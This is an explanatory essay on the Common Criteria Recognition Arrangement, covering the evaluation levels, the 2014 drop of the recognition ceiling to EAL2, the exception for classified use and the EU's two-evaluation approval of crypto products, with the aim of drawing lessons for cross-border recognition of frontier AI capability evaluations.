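# The limits of mutual recognition under the Common Criteria, and what they suggest for recognising foreign assessments of frontier AI

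## What a Common Criteria certificate says, and what recognising it means

The Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating a manufacturer's security claims about an IT product such as a database, an operating system or a smart card. The governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands developed it in the 1990s to replace separate American, Canadian and European standards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work. If both are satisfied, the national body issues a certificate.

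Even when two countries use the same standard, a manufacturer avoids a second evaluation abroad only if the foreign government accepts the certificate issued at home. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) was set up to secure that acceptance. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the original arrangement in 1998, under an earlier name. Thirteen countries took part in the May 2000 version (Common Criteria, 2000), and a revised version followed in 2014. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, counted 31 members in March 2021, of which 17 authorised their own certificates and 14 only accepted those of other countries. Cyprus joined the second group in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Because the arrangement has run for more than 25 years, it is a natural place to look for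 guidance on whether governments will accept each other's tests of the most capable AI models.

### From the vendor's claims to a certificate

A company that makes an appliance for sending files between government offices, and wants to sell it in several countries, starts by writing a security target. This document sets out which part of the product the laboratory is to examine and which security properties the company claims for it. Sun and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind such a document. It starts from threats (an attacker may try to intercept the traffic), the customer's own rules (staff archive the audit logs every seven days) and assumptions about the setting (the appliance stands in a secure area and never connects to an insecure network). The company uses these to derive objectives for the product and its surroundings. For example, the appliance has to keep files confidential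 on their way to the server, and the customer has to train the people who use it. Finally, the company picks requirements from the standard's catalogue. Functional requirements are the security features themselves, such as user identification or cryptographic support. Assurance requirements concern the evidence that those features work as claimed.

The vendor thus has considerable control over what the certificate covers. If the security target assumes that the product is kept in a secure area, the laboratory has no reason to test what happens when an intruder opens the case. Protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements for a class of products, limit this control. Users or groups of users usually write them, and a buyer who insists on one can compare rival products on the same terms. Some profiles also prescribe the tests, to make results more consistent across laboratories.

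The company then contracts with a laboratory. Laboratories are independent of the developers whose products they examine, and most work commercially. Under the Common Criteria arrangement of 2000, a laboratory normally has to pass two checks. An accreditation body confirms that it is impartial and generally competent. The national certification body then licenses it to evaluate IT security, which includes checking that it can protect sensitive information. The laboratory studies the documents, checks the company's own tests, runs further ones and looks for ways to break in. It sends its detailed findings to the certification body in an evaluation technical report.

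The certification body oversees all the laboratories in its national scheme. It leaves the hands-on testing to them, but monitors ongoing evaluations and reviews each technical report to check that the laboratory applied the criteria correctly and that its conclusions follow from the evidence. If the review goes well, it publishes a certificate and a certification report, and adds the appliance to its public list of certified products. The certificate applies to one version of the appliance in one configuration, so it does not cover the next release, or the same version with a feature switched on that the laboratory had switched off. The certification report must also list threats that the product does not counter, because, as the drafters observed, some clients will otherwise assume that it does.

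### What the seven levels measure

The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7, determines how much the laboratory reads and tests. Part 5 of the standard (Common Criteria, 2022) defines each level as a package of assurance requirements. A newer edition of Part 5, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the seven levels. According to its foreword, the main changes are updated terminology and corrected mistakes. In the table below, each row adds to the one above it.

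| Level | What the evaluator reads | What the evaluator tests | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | A short security target, the interface specification, the user guidance | The product as customers receive it, with a search for publicly known weaknesses | No stated strength |
| EAL2, structurally tested | A full security target, a basic description of design and architecture, the developer's test evidence | A sample of the developer's tests, and weaknesses that the design suggests | Basic |
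| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller design, and evidence of security controls where the developer works | The security functions, with more complete coverage | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The design module by module, and part of the implementation (for software, the source code) | Weaknesses that the implementation reveals | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation with defined meanings | Weaknesses, through a more methodical search | Moderate |
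| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a complete mapping of the implementation | The security functions, with rigorous coverage | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A mathematical presentation of the high-level design | All of the developer's tests, and the product down to its implementation | High |

A laboratory can evaluate a product at EAL1 cheaply and without the developer's help. From EAL2 up, it needs the developer's design information and test results. At EAL4 the developer must make the implementation of all the security functions available, although the evaluator studies only a subset to understand how they behave. The Common Criteria standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economic for an existing product line. The developer of an EAL5 product probably designed it for that level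 from the start. EAL7 is currently practical only for products whose security functions are few and narrow enough for extensive mathematical analysis.

The evaluator's file on a product becomes more useful to a competitor or a hostile intelligence service as the assurance level rises. An evaluator at EAL2 knows the outline of the design, while an evaluator at EAL5 or above has the implementation and has spent a long time working out how a capable attacker might defeat the product.

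Vendors can also add individual requirements to a level, which is called augmentation. They often add flaw remediation, which covers how the developer handles security flaws found later.

A level records how deeply a product was examined. Sun and colleagues state explicitly that it does not measure how secure the product is, since two products at the same level have met the same assurance requirements but may have very different security features. A product with a few modest security claims can reach a high level, while a much better defended one may hold only EAL2 because its maker did not pay for a higher-level evaluation. India's official scheme, Common Criteria India, gives buyers the same caution. A higher level gives more reason for confidence only when both products' security targets contain the features the buyer needs.

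An assurance level also does not measure how dangerous a product is. The standard recommends EAL1 where the threats are not serious and EAL6 where valuable assets face significant risks, so in practice products with higher stakes tend to be examined more deeply. But this depends on someone choosing the level to match the stakes. The definition of EAL6 does not describe what would happen if the product failed, or what harm a person could do with it.

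### What a government accepts when it recognises a certificate

Our file-transfer appliance now has a certificate from, say, Canada, and a German ministry is thinking of buying it. Recognition lets the ministry rely on the Canadian certificate as it would on a German one. Germany's certification body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), explains in *International recognition of IT security certificates* that recognition agreements avoid the need to certify the same product in several countries.

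Recognition has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. In the glossary of the 2014 arrangement, it means acknowledging that the foreign evaluation and certification appear professional, and intending to give the certificate equal weight. The Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 has the same two elements and states the conditions. The laboratory must have used the accepted criteria and methods, a certification body that the members have approved must have overseen the work, and the certificate and its report must serve the arrangement's objectives. So Germany accepts that Canadian evaluators did their job properly, without claiming to have examined the appliance itself and agreed with them. The word "appear" is fair because the recognising government has usually not seen the detailed findings.

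The members were careful to promise little beyond that. Under Article 18, a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty of the product, and a government that recognises it does not vouch for the foreign body's report. Under the same article, members accept that the arrangement has no binding effect in national, international or European Community law, that it gives outsiders no rights, and that members will not try to enforce it in any court. A vendor therefore has no claim under the CCRA if a foreign ministry ignores its valid certificate. Elsewhere, the arrangement describes the members' commitments as things they "plan to" or "should" do.

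Members first try to settle disputes by talking, then take them to a Management Committee on which all members sit. If that fails, a member may stop recognising the certificates in question, provided it notifies the Committee. Any member can leave the arrangement by writing to the others. Countries that issue certificates probably comply because they want their own certificates to be recognised abroad, though the drafters do not say so.

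Recognition has two limits that apply even when members are not in dispute. A member may decline to recognise a certificate for a use that involves classified information. Recognition also stops at a fixed level, which was EAL4 in the 2000 version of the arrangement. Since 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the limit has been EAL2 for products without an internationally agreed protection profile.

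### What crosses the border

Each member sends the others a copy of every certificate and certification report it authorises, along with its list of certified products. The German ministry can therefore read about the appliance's security policy, its main components, the configuration the laboratory examined, and the approach, depth and results of the tests. It also receives the security target, with proprietary technical details removed or paraphrased.

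Countries that recognise a certificate do not normally receive the evaluation technical report. An annex to the 2000 Common Criteria arrangement says this report contains all the laboratory's verdicts and the justification for each, as well as errors made during the product's development and any exploitable vulnerabilities the evaluators found. It may also contain protected information, which ranges from trade secrets and personal data to material whose disclosure would damage national security. The public certification report should contain no protected information. The members dropped this description of the technical report from the corresponding annex when they revised the arrangement in 2014.

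Members commit to sharing information that bears on how the arrangement works, as far as their laws allow. However, they can share a third party's commercial secrets and other protected information only with that party's prior written agreement. Under the 2000 preamble, members also plan to encourage the sponsors of evaluations to pass results on to interested parties. A foreign government that wants to see how the laboratory reached its verdict on the appliance will usually have to ask the company.

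### How certification bodies earn each other's trust

If the German ministry cannot read the technical report, its confidence has to come from what it knows about the people who did. Members get that knowledge through shadow certification, a procedure in the Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 in which foreign experts closely follow a real evaluation to judge whether a certification body is competent.

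A certification body that wants its certificates recognised applies through the government member in its country. It submits its quality manual, its rules for licensing laboratories, its rules for protecting commercial secrets and at least two certificates with their reports. It then proposes at least two products with a claim to EAL3 or EAL4, and the Management Committee picks one. The applicant pays for two experts from established members, who form the core of the assessment team, and other members may add experts at their own expense. The experts decide how much of the evaluation they need to follow. Within a month of finishing, they recommend acceptance or rejection. The body is accepted only if all existing members consent.

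The choice of EAL3 or EAL4 is sensible because these were the two highest levels that members recognised at the time. The experts therefore watched the applicant do the hardest work that it wanted other members to trust.

Approved bodies should face a similar assessment at least every five years. For this assessment, the arrangement lists the papers that the visitors should receive, including the evaluation technical report and any written comments the certification body made on it. The parties first sign a non-disclosure agreement. A small foreign team therefore does see the most sensitive document, but only for one product and perhaps twice in a decade. Members examine one evaluation in depth and infer that the others are sound. The strength of that inference is doubtful, since a body that knows it has visitors will presumably assign its best people to the evaluation.

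A second weakness is that periodic assessment is voluntary. It requires the written consent of the government that represents the certification body, and that government may withdraw consent even during the assessment. If the experts find shortcomings, the body has up to six months to show that it has corrected them.

Documents containing protected information are marked "RA in Confidence" (RA stands for recognition arrangement). Paper copies carry the marking on every page and are posted in two envelopes, with the marking only on the inner one. Recipients may make copies only for a clear operational reason. Access is limited to the receiving organisation's own staff and, if its head allows it, government officials with a need to know. The duty of confidence is meant to continue after the arrangement ends. The rules rely on professionals who have agreed to keep manufacturers' secrets, and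 don't require security clearance. Members agree extra protection for more sensitive information case by case.

The members changed their position on who may run a certification body. In the 2000 preamble, they accepted that governmental and non-governmental bodies could both do trustworthy work, and that the arrangement should provide for both. They reserved recognition for governments, because it involves decisions and commitments that only a government can make, and only government organisations could join. A private body could still issue the certificate if a government authorised it. The 2014 preamble excludes purely commercial certification bodies, on the ground that recognition needs trust between governments. Private laboratories can still do the testing, but a company can no longer oversee the laboratories and issue the certificate on which another state will rely on its own authority.

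Governments now examine AI models as well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out, or substantially help with, a severe harm such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. An AI institute is any government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluators of the file-transfer appliance tested whether it could withstand an attacker, whereas AI institute staff running a dangerous-capability evaluation test how much a model could help one.

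## How the recognition ceiling fell from EAL4 to EAL2

The members of the Common Criteria arrangement agreed unanimously to lower their assurance ceiling, the highest level at which they recognise each other's certificates. The change was part of a reform whose first stated aim was to make certified products more secure.

### The first agreements

The five original members signed the first agreement on 5 October 1998. According to Troy, of the US standards institute NIST, writing in *Common Criteria News*, the Netherlands had also sponsored the standard but held off signing because its evaluation programme was not yet in place. He described the agreement as covering Common Criteria evaluations carried out in the signatories' countries, but did not mention an assurance level. GCN (1998), an American newspaper for government IT staff, reported that the agreement would eventually replace two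 American standards, one of them the National Security Agency's "Orange Book".

Australia and New Zealand joined next, bringing the number of countries to seven. Before admitting them, the existing members had the two countries' joint evaluation programme assessed, according to NSA's *Australia and New Zealand Join International Computer Security Product Arrangement*.

The thirteen-country version took effect on 23 May 2000. Its title no longer contained the word "mutual", perhaps because the new text allowed countries to accept certificates without issuing any. Article 2 set the ceiling by committing Common Criteria members to recognise claims of compliance with any of the assurance components required for EAL1 to EAL4. A component is a single requirement on the evidence, such as giving the evaluator part of the source code. Members could add levels or components at any time if they all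 agreed. The article had no provision for removing levels, so the drafters seem to have expected that any change would raise the ceiling.

### The complaints that led to reform

By 2012 both buyers and vendors had grievances. IPA, the agency that certifies products in Japan, summarised them in *CCRA/ICCC 2013報告* (2013), a briefing on that year's negotiations. Governments had written different protection profiles for the same kinds of product, so a vendor might have to put one product through several evaluations. The common evaluation method was abstract enough to suit every type of product, so it gave laboratories no concrete tests for any particular type, and the quality of their work varied. An evaluation at around EAL4 could take about 18 months. By then the vendor might have missed its chance to sell, and government buyers could not get the current version.

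The remaining complaint was about security targets that vendors wrote themselves. Some left a product's essential security functions out of the evaluation, and others assumed conditions of use that no customer could create. So a product could earn a genuine EAL4 certificate and still be useless to a government buyer.

The Management Committee met in Paris on 17 September 2012 and agreed on a plan for reform. The first point in CCRA's *Vision Statement* was that ordinary commercial products needed to become more secure without a severe effect on their price or on how soon customers could buy them. To achieve this, groups of experts would write common requirements, or profiles, for each type of product. The remaining points, which IPA published in Japanese as CCRA's *ビジョンステートメント*, were that members should base recognition on a common level that the profiles could achieve, and that vendors should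 use their own security targets only where no profile existed or applied. Recognition of products evaluated against a vendor's own target should stop at EAL2.

The lower ceiling was meant to raise security. When a vendor leaves essential functions out of the evaluation, a laboratory that reads the source code learns a great deal about the wrong parts of the product. The buyer may learn more from a shallower examination against a list of requirements that governments and experts have agreed on. But this argument works only if such lists exist, and in 2012 none did.

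All members supported the new profiles, but two disagreed with the EAL2 limit for everything else. The CCRA Management Committee recorded the disagreement when it published the statement, without naming the two countries, and planned further workshops to persuade them. It evidently succeeded, because any change to the arrangement needed unanimous consent and every member had confirmed by July 2014 that it was ready to sign.

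Some of the evaluation industry was scornful. The laboratory company atsec concluded in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some governments had apparently stopped trusting other countries' certificates at the levels they used to accept. Atsec was an outsider inferring this from a published plan, and the Committee gave no such reason, but the inference fits IPA's remark about uneven laboratories.

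### How governments and vendors write a collaborative profile

The members called the new documents collaborative protection profiles. An international group endorsed by the Management Committee writes each one. IPA described a profile as a minimum set of functions combined with an achievable level of assurance. Each profile comes with supporting documents that specify which tests the evaluator runs.

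Governments interested in a product type start the process by forming a working group and agreeing on a short paper. It covers what the product is for, what it has to protect, the attacker's access and resources, and which security requirements are essential. Each government also states publicly how it will treat the requirements in its own purchasing. Vendors, laboratories, certification bodies and independent specialists then form an international technical community. They define the threats, write the detailed requirements and test methods, and put the drafts out for public comment. The arrangement's committees approve the final profile.

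This process is slow. The pilot project, on USB storage devices, involved eleven countries in November 2013, with a weekly conference call and six meetings a year. The community released a preliminary draft for public review in August 2015. Common Criteria's *News and Events*, which runs to the end of December 2025, has no later entry announcing a finished profile. A group working on databases was drafting its essential requirements in 2013 and published its profile in June 2020.

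In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Helmut Kurth explained part of the difficulty, having spent 18 months helping to write a protection profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on the security features that every operating system should have, but agreeing on how evaluators should check them was, in his words, "hard to impossible". The two operating systems used as examples had different customers and architectures, and their developers held very different views of assurance. When the group asked whether an evaluator could look at the source code of an open-source product, one national scheme initially refused, arguing that this would make evaluations impossible to compare.

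Kurth is a critic with a commercial stake in evaluations, but the anecdote points to a real trade-off. The more a recognition arrangement requires repeatable results, the less room it has for examination that depends on the evaluator's skill. Two laboratories that follow the same list of tests should get the same result, but they may well find different weaknesses when they read the same source code, because one has better people.

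### Article 2 since 2014

The members agreed on the revised text in principle at a meeting in Florida in September 2013. Each country then put it through legal review, and 26 governments ratified it on 8 September 2014. Under the new Article 2, as the Committee's chair set it out on the Common Criteria site, members recognise a certificate that claims compliance with the assurance components of one of the following:

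- a collaborative protection profile, developed through an endorsed international technical community, whose assurance activities come from levels up to and including EAL4, plus flaw remediation;
- EAL1 or EAL2, plus flaw remediation.

Flaw remediation is the only addition that members recognise above the level itself. They also recognise certificates for protection profiles, as distinct from products.

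The ceiling under the first route is usually EAL2 because, as IPA explained, a collaborative profile should as a rule contain only components up to that level. The technical community drafting a profile may go as far as EAL4, but for each type of product it has to show that laboratories in different countries would be able to reproduce the work, and the members have to approve.

A vendor cannot exceed a collaborative profile on its own initiative either. In atsec's *The Price to Pay* (2012), lead evaluator Rasma Mozuraite Araby examined the vision statement from a government customer's point of view. A certificate that claims conformity with a collaborative profile may not include additional security functions or higher assurance requirements, so a customer who needs either has to get the product evaluated outside the arrangement. Mozuraite Araby predicted that vendors would have to repeat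 evaluations in different countries and that governments would pay more.

She was right that the EAL2 limit would apply widely at first. Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website in August 2013, and none was collaborative. The first four collaborative profiles came out on 27 February 2015, so for almost six months after ratification no newly submitted product could use the first route. Two of the four covered disk encryption, one covered network devices and one covered firewalls.

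Transition rules made the change gradual. Members still recognised certificates already issued under the old arrangement, and products that a certification body had accepted for evaluation before ratification could proceed under the old terms. For 36 months, until 8 September 2017, members also recognised re-certifications and maintenance updates under those terms, so a vendor could release a new version of an EAL4 product during that period without losing recognition.

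### A German firewall in Japan

Suppose a German company makes a firewall, writes its own security target without using a collaborative profile, and obtains an EAL4 certificate from BSI, the German certification body. If a Japanese government agency is considering the firewall, how much of the German evaluation it can rely on depends on the date.

| What BSI did | What the Japanese agency should recognise |
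|---|---|
| Issued the certificate in 2010 | EAL4 |
| Accepted the application in early 2014 and issued the certificate in 2015 | EAL4, under the transition rules |
| Re-certified an updated version of the 2010 product in 2016 | EAL4, under the transition rules |
| Accepted a new application in 2017 and issued the certificate in 2018 | EAL2 |

In 2010, under the arrangement, the agency should have given the German certificate the same weight as a Japanese one. The German laboratory had studied the firewall's design module by module, read part of its source code and checked that the firewall could resist an attacker of "enhanced-basic" strength.

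The laboratory did the same work for the 2018 certificate, which still lists EAL4. According to BSI, when a certificate includes components above the ceiling, members recognise the results for those components at the ceiling. The Japanese agency therefore accepts the certificate, but only at EAL2. It recognises that the firewall resists a basic attacker, but does not recognise the laboratory's examination of the source code. The mark on the German certificate is accompanied by a text for buyers stating whether and how far the arrangement covers the certificate.

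The extra work still counts in Germany, and potentially in those European countries that have a separate agreement, but it has no standing in Japan under Article 2. The Japanese agency can still read the German certification report and judge the firewall for itself. If its rules require recognised assurance at EAL4, however, the company will need a second evaluation, even though a competent laboratory has already examined the firewall to that depth.

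The company could instead have used the collaborative profile for firewalls, available since February 2015. Japan would recognise everything the profile requires, but the certificate could not mention the deeper examination or any security feature outside the profile. A company whose German customers want EAL4 and whose foreign customers want the profile may need two certificates. Vendors were in a similar position even before the reform. *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), by the laboratory atsec, reports one vendor saying that it was evaluating its product in one place and getting two certificates for it.

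### The American preference for profiles

The United States had its own reasons to care less about levels. From 1983, American evaluators had graded products into ranked classes under the Orange Book. According to IPA, the United States began using Common Criteria evaluations against protection profiles in 2000. By 2013 the American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), was evaluating products against US government-approved profiles, including one for network devices.

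Under a profile of this kind, the vendor does not choose an assurance level. The government decides which functions the product must have and how the laboratory will test them, and the vendor's security target must follow the profile. The strictest version of this rule is called exact conformance. According to atsec's *As you like it*, exact conformance appeared briefly in the Common Criteria but was gone by version 3.1, released in 2006. Profile writers still kept using the idea. In 2017 the members began a trial of formal rules for it, covering all new evaluations against collaborative profiles.

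US purchasing policy gave vendors a reason to follow the profiles. CNSSP-11, which took effect in July 2013, covers commercial security products that US agencies buy to protect information on national security systems. According to IPA's summary, these products must meet NIAP's requirements, and agency heads must choose evaluated products from NIAP's list. A product evaluated at a high assurance level against a security target the vendor wrote itself will presumably not get onto that list.

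American profiles also shaped the international ones. In 2013 IPA expected collaborative projects for nine product types, and the US government already had profiles for several of them, including mobile devices, firewalls and encryption. Kurth objected that such profiles served national requirements and had not been written cooperatively, as the reform called for. To the American side, the reform looked like an extension of a method it already used at home. At the September 2013 conference in Florida, Debora Plunkett of the National Security Agency called evaluation against collaborative profiles the first step towards using the standard in government purchasing and promoting recognition.

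### Gaps below the ceiling

A certificate well below the recognition ceiling can still fail to get a product into a foreign market, even though, according to the Common Criteria website, all signatories recognise the certificates.

The most important reason is that recognition and purchasing are separate decisions. A government that recognises a foreign EAL2 certificate accepts that the evaluators did their work properly. It may still require its own agencies to buy only products that meet a particular profile, as the United States does for national security systems. The German firewall company therefore cannot complain that the Americans refused its certificate, though they have asked for a different one. Governments' published statements on each collaborative profile have the same effect, since every member decides for itself how to use the profile in procurement. Vendors noticed this gap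 early. In 2013, one that was trying to satisfy American and other customers at once told atsec that the arrangement was hardly an arrangement any longer.

Recognition may also depend on a certificate's age. In 2013 the members were still discussing whether evaluation results should expire and whether laboratories should re-examine products periodically. In July 2017 they decided to limit the validity of certificates to five years. Since 1 June 2019, certificates older than that have moved from the main list on the Common Criteria site to an archive, unless the certification body extends them. But BSI describes certificates issued before September 2014 as still recognised under the old rules, and gives no end date. A buyer who finds our firewall's 2010 certificate in the archive could reasonably wonder whether it is still recognised. The more practical worry is that nobody has checked the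 product for known weaknesses since it was certified.

A member can also recognise certificates while doubting that they matter much. The United Kingdom, one of the five original signatories, stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole, and that there was little demand for it from British vendors and buyers. The UK still recognises foreign certificates, which it says give "a level of confidence in their respective products".

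### Membership today

Countries have kept joining despite this. Belgium and Jordan joined in December 2024, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus followed in the summer of 2025, bringing the total to 36. All five accept certificates without issuing any. The last country to start issuing them was Qatar, in March 2023, when 18 national schemes were doing so. About half of the members therefore recognise other countries' certificates without issuing their own, which gives them access to evaluated products without paying for laboratories and a certification body. That cost can be considerable. Singapore withdrew from the arrangement in 2015 because it could not resource its programme adequately, but it returned a year later and began issuing certificates in 2019.

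The members' announcements up to the end of 2025 include new participants, new profiles and guidance on evaluating products in the cloud, but no revision of the arrangement. The current revision work concerns the standard. In March 2026 the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, reported in its *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) that the final ballots on parts of ISO/IEC 15408 would close at the end of that month. A new edition of the standard can change what evaluators do at EAL2 or EAL4, but moving the ceiling would again take the consent of every member.

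## Products for classified use, and why their approval stayed national

The recognition ceiling depends on the certificate's level, so a Japanese agency recognises the German firewall at EAL2 whether it wants it for a museum or a ministry. The arrangement's other limit, in Article 3, depends on the buyer's purpose. A government considering a product for protecting classified information may refuse a foreign certificate at any level, including EAL1.

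The European agreements show that the limit on classified use is separate from the limit on evaluation level, though both often affect the same device because products that guard secrets usually go through deep evaluations. The *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999), named after SOG-IS, a group of senior European officials for information security, committed member states to recognise every conforming certificate, and its article on scope set no highest level. Members could still refuse a certificate when a product was to protect classified information. The next version (2010) introduced a ceiling of EAL4, with higher levels in agreed product fields, and kept the exception for classified information. So a Dutch ministry could refuse a French certificate for a classified use even in a field where the Netherlands recognised French work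 above EAL4.

### What Article 3 permits

Article 3 of the Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 lets a member decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would make it act against national, international or European Community law. The article's second sentence, which begins with the words "in particular", deals with classified information.

This second sentence applies when a government is considering a product for a particular "application", or use, so the government can invoke it while still choosing what to buy. The use must involve protecting information that carries a security classification or an equivalent protective marking. Each state decides for itself which information that is, and the marking can rest on a statute, an administrative regulation or an official obligation. In principle, a government could widen the exception by changing its own marking rules, without asking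 the other members.

Members "may" decline, so a government that is satisfied with a foreign certificate for its less sensitive secrets can rely on it. A refusal applies "in respect of that application only". A ministry that rejects a Canadian certificate for its diplomatic telegrams cannot use this sentence to justify rejecting it when a public library wants the same product.

The refusing government does not have to find fault with the evaluation, give a reason or tell anyone, so the arrangement produces no count of how often governments use the exception.

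The words "in particular" leave some legal doubt. A strict reader could treat the second sentence as an example of the first, and a government would then need a law that forbids it to rely on the foreign certificate. It seems more natural to read the classification as sufficient on its own, because the second sentence itself permits a government to decline. The 1999 wording supports this reading, since members under the older SOG-IS text simply had "no obligation" to recognise a certificate for such a use.

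In practice the doubt probably matters little, because a state that wants to control these products can write the requirement into its own law. France and Germany seem to have taken this view in the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) between their cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI. The agreement covers quick evaluations, with a default budget of 25 working days. It keeps the general sentence about conflicts with law but has no sentence on classified information. If French law requires French approval for a classified system, France can presumably still refuse a German certificate. The two agencies also agreed to mark any exceptions in their public product lists, which members of the Common Criteria arrangement do not have to do.

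The exception in Article 3 is worded narrowly, but under the 2000 text Common Criteria members may also cite it as a reason not to publish brief particulars of a product certified in another member country, which they should otherwise do. A government could therefore leave a product off its list because of a single classified use, and buyers with no classified use for it would not find it there.

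### Separate agreements for sensitive systems

In the 2000 preamble, the drafters called it likely that states would buy, certify and recognise some sensitive government systems under separate bilateral or multilateral agreements. The arrangement does not constrain such agreements, and the exceptions in Article 3 do not apply to them. If Canada and the United Kingdom had separately agreed to accept each other's approvals of an encryption device, neither could have cited Article 3 to refuse them.

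In 2010 the SOG-IS members put the same reservation into Article 3 itself, directly after the classified-use exception. They left out the statement that the exception does not apply within a separate agreement, although that follows if the agreement is truly separate.

The preamble therefore weakens Article 3 as evidence that states will not rely on each other where secrets are concerned. The article shows only that they would not promise to rely on each other in an arrangement open to any country the members unanimously admit. A smaller group could go further, as the European Union has for encryption products.

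### How governments approve products themselves

A Common Criteria certificate confirms that a product meets its vendor's claims, while approval for classified use gives permission to use the product for a stated purpose. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), a crypto approval authority approves an encryption product to protect information up to a defined classification in its operational environment. A second authority must then accredit the whole system in which the product will run. Accreditation includes a written statement of the remaining risk, which a responsible authority formally accepts.

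That last step largely explains why approval stayed national. A German evaluator can tell the Spanish government how well a device resists attack, but cannot accept a risk to Spanish secrets on Spain's behalf. If the device fails, the state that relied on the certificate bears the loss alone.

Doubts about foreign evaluators' competence are a less convincing explanation, because many of the same agencies handle both ordinary products and those for classified use. The signatories in 2000 included the US National Security Agency (NSA), Germany's BSI, the British agency CESG (then part of the signals intelligence service GCHQ) and Australia's Defence Signals Directorate (DSD). These agencies agreed to trust each other's certificates for ordinary products but kept control of the equipment that protected their own governments' secrets.

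In the United States, the NSA itself certifies high-grade encryption equipment for classified information. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme also lets government users protect classified data with commercial products if they combine two independent layers of encryption, so that a flaw in one layer does not expose the data. The products need a Common Criteria evaluation against an approved profile, but the NSA still decides which products qualify and how users may combine them.

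Around 2010 the United Kingdom's CESG developed Commercial Product Assurance, a national scheme aimed mainly at central government departments with data to protect. CESG intended it to replace the Common Criteria in British government use. The scheme had no mutual recognition agreement, so a vendor that passed the British tests could not normally use the result abroad. A Common Criteria certificate presumably did little to help a foreign vendor sell to a department that wanted the British assurance.

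National review can extend beyond the wording of Article 3, as it did in Australia. In *Evaluated Products*, its guidance for Australian agencies from around 2000, DSD undertook to recognise all appropriate foreign certificates automatically. But it warned that products evaluated overseas might carry caveats for government use, and that it would have to review cryptographic products before agencies used them. The warning applied to government agencies in general and did not mention classified information, so a tax office buying a foreign encryption device would also have needed DSD's review. This is consistent with the arrangement, which leaves purchasing conditions to each government.

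### The second evaluation in the European Union

The EU's own classified information passes between its institutions and 27 national governments. The equipment at both ends of a link has to work together, so none of them could sensibly insist on using only equipment it had approved on its own. The member states needed a common procedure and adopted one with two evaluations.

The 2013 decision defines four classifications by the harm that disclosure could do. At the lowest, RESTRICTED, disclosure could be disadvantageous to the EU or a member state. At CONFIDENTIAL it could harm essential interests, at SECRET it could seriously harm them, and at TOP SECRET it could cause them exceptionally grave harm. The Council of the European Union, in which the member states' governments meet, approves encryption products for SECRET and above, and its Secretary-General approves them for the two lower levels.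 A member state may also protect information at those two lower levels within its own national systems using a product that only its own authority has approved.

The Council of the European Union's *IA Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process for Cryptographic Products* (2026), adopted in April 2026, sets out the current procedure for general-purpose products:

1. The authority of the producing member state evaluates the product and approves it nationally.
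2. A qualified authority from another member state, one that had no part in designing or making the product, evaluates it again. It sends a letter of recommendation and its report to the Council's General Secretariat.
3. The Secretariat checks the papers for completeness and sends the letter to the member states' information security experts, who have two weeks to comment or ask for more time.
4. The Council's Security Committee has a further two weeks.
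5. After formal approval, the Secretariat adds the product to a public list.

The experts receive only the letter by default, but they can request the evaluation report and the operating instructions. The second evaluator has to go into more detail when the product will protect more highly classified information. The depth of examination therefore depends directly on the harm at stake, unlike under the Common Criteria.

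The criteria for approving products for classified use are less open than those under the 1999 SOG-IS agreement, which had to be publicly available. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Policy on Cryptography* (2023) links the strength of a product to the classification it may protect. It was written in 2011, and most of it is still secret. In 2023 the Council released a cover note explaining the policy's purpose but kept the requirements classified.

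The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)*, published in January 2026, names both evaluators for each of its 59 entries. The counts by country are below.

| Country | First evaluations | Second evaluations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Germany | 29 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 13 | 19 |
| France | 11 | 12 |
| Sweden | 3 | 5 |
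| Italy | 1 | 8 |
| Czech Republic | 1 | 0 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 |

The list's entry for the Färist Mobile encryptor looks wrong. It gives Spain as the first evaluator and Sweden as the second, but a Swedish company makes the encryptor, and the second evaluator's country is supposed to have no part in making the product. Either the Secretariat put the two agencies in the wrong order or someone made an exception to the rule.

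In 20 of the 59 entries, Germany's BSI and the Dutch communications security agency checked each other's work. Both agencies signed the 2010 SOG-IS agreement, under which they accept each other's certificates so that nobody has to repeat an evaluation. They know each other well and evidently consider each other competent, yet one of them still evaluates a product again when it will protect EU classified information.

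### Recognition or organised duplication?

When two countries evaluate the same product, they duplicate work. The Dutch agency carries out its own evaluation rather than simply relying on the German result, though its evaluation may be less detailed if the product is only for RESTRICTED information.

The other 25 member states examine a letter, and possibly a report, and then rely on a product that none of their own evaluators has tested. For them the procedure is close to recognition, even at SECRET. They have better evidence than a Common Criteria member normally gets, because two governments have examined the product and the second evaluator's report is available on request. Each state can also object before the approval, whereas a Common Criteria member receives a certificate after the certification body has decided.

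This reliance is considerable, because authorities from only five countries carried out all the second evaluations in the table. An authority needs accreditation against the Council's criteria to do this work, and smaller states may not have enough specialists to qualify. They could refuse to use products they had not tested, but would then have few to choose from.

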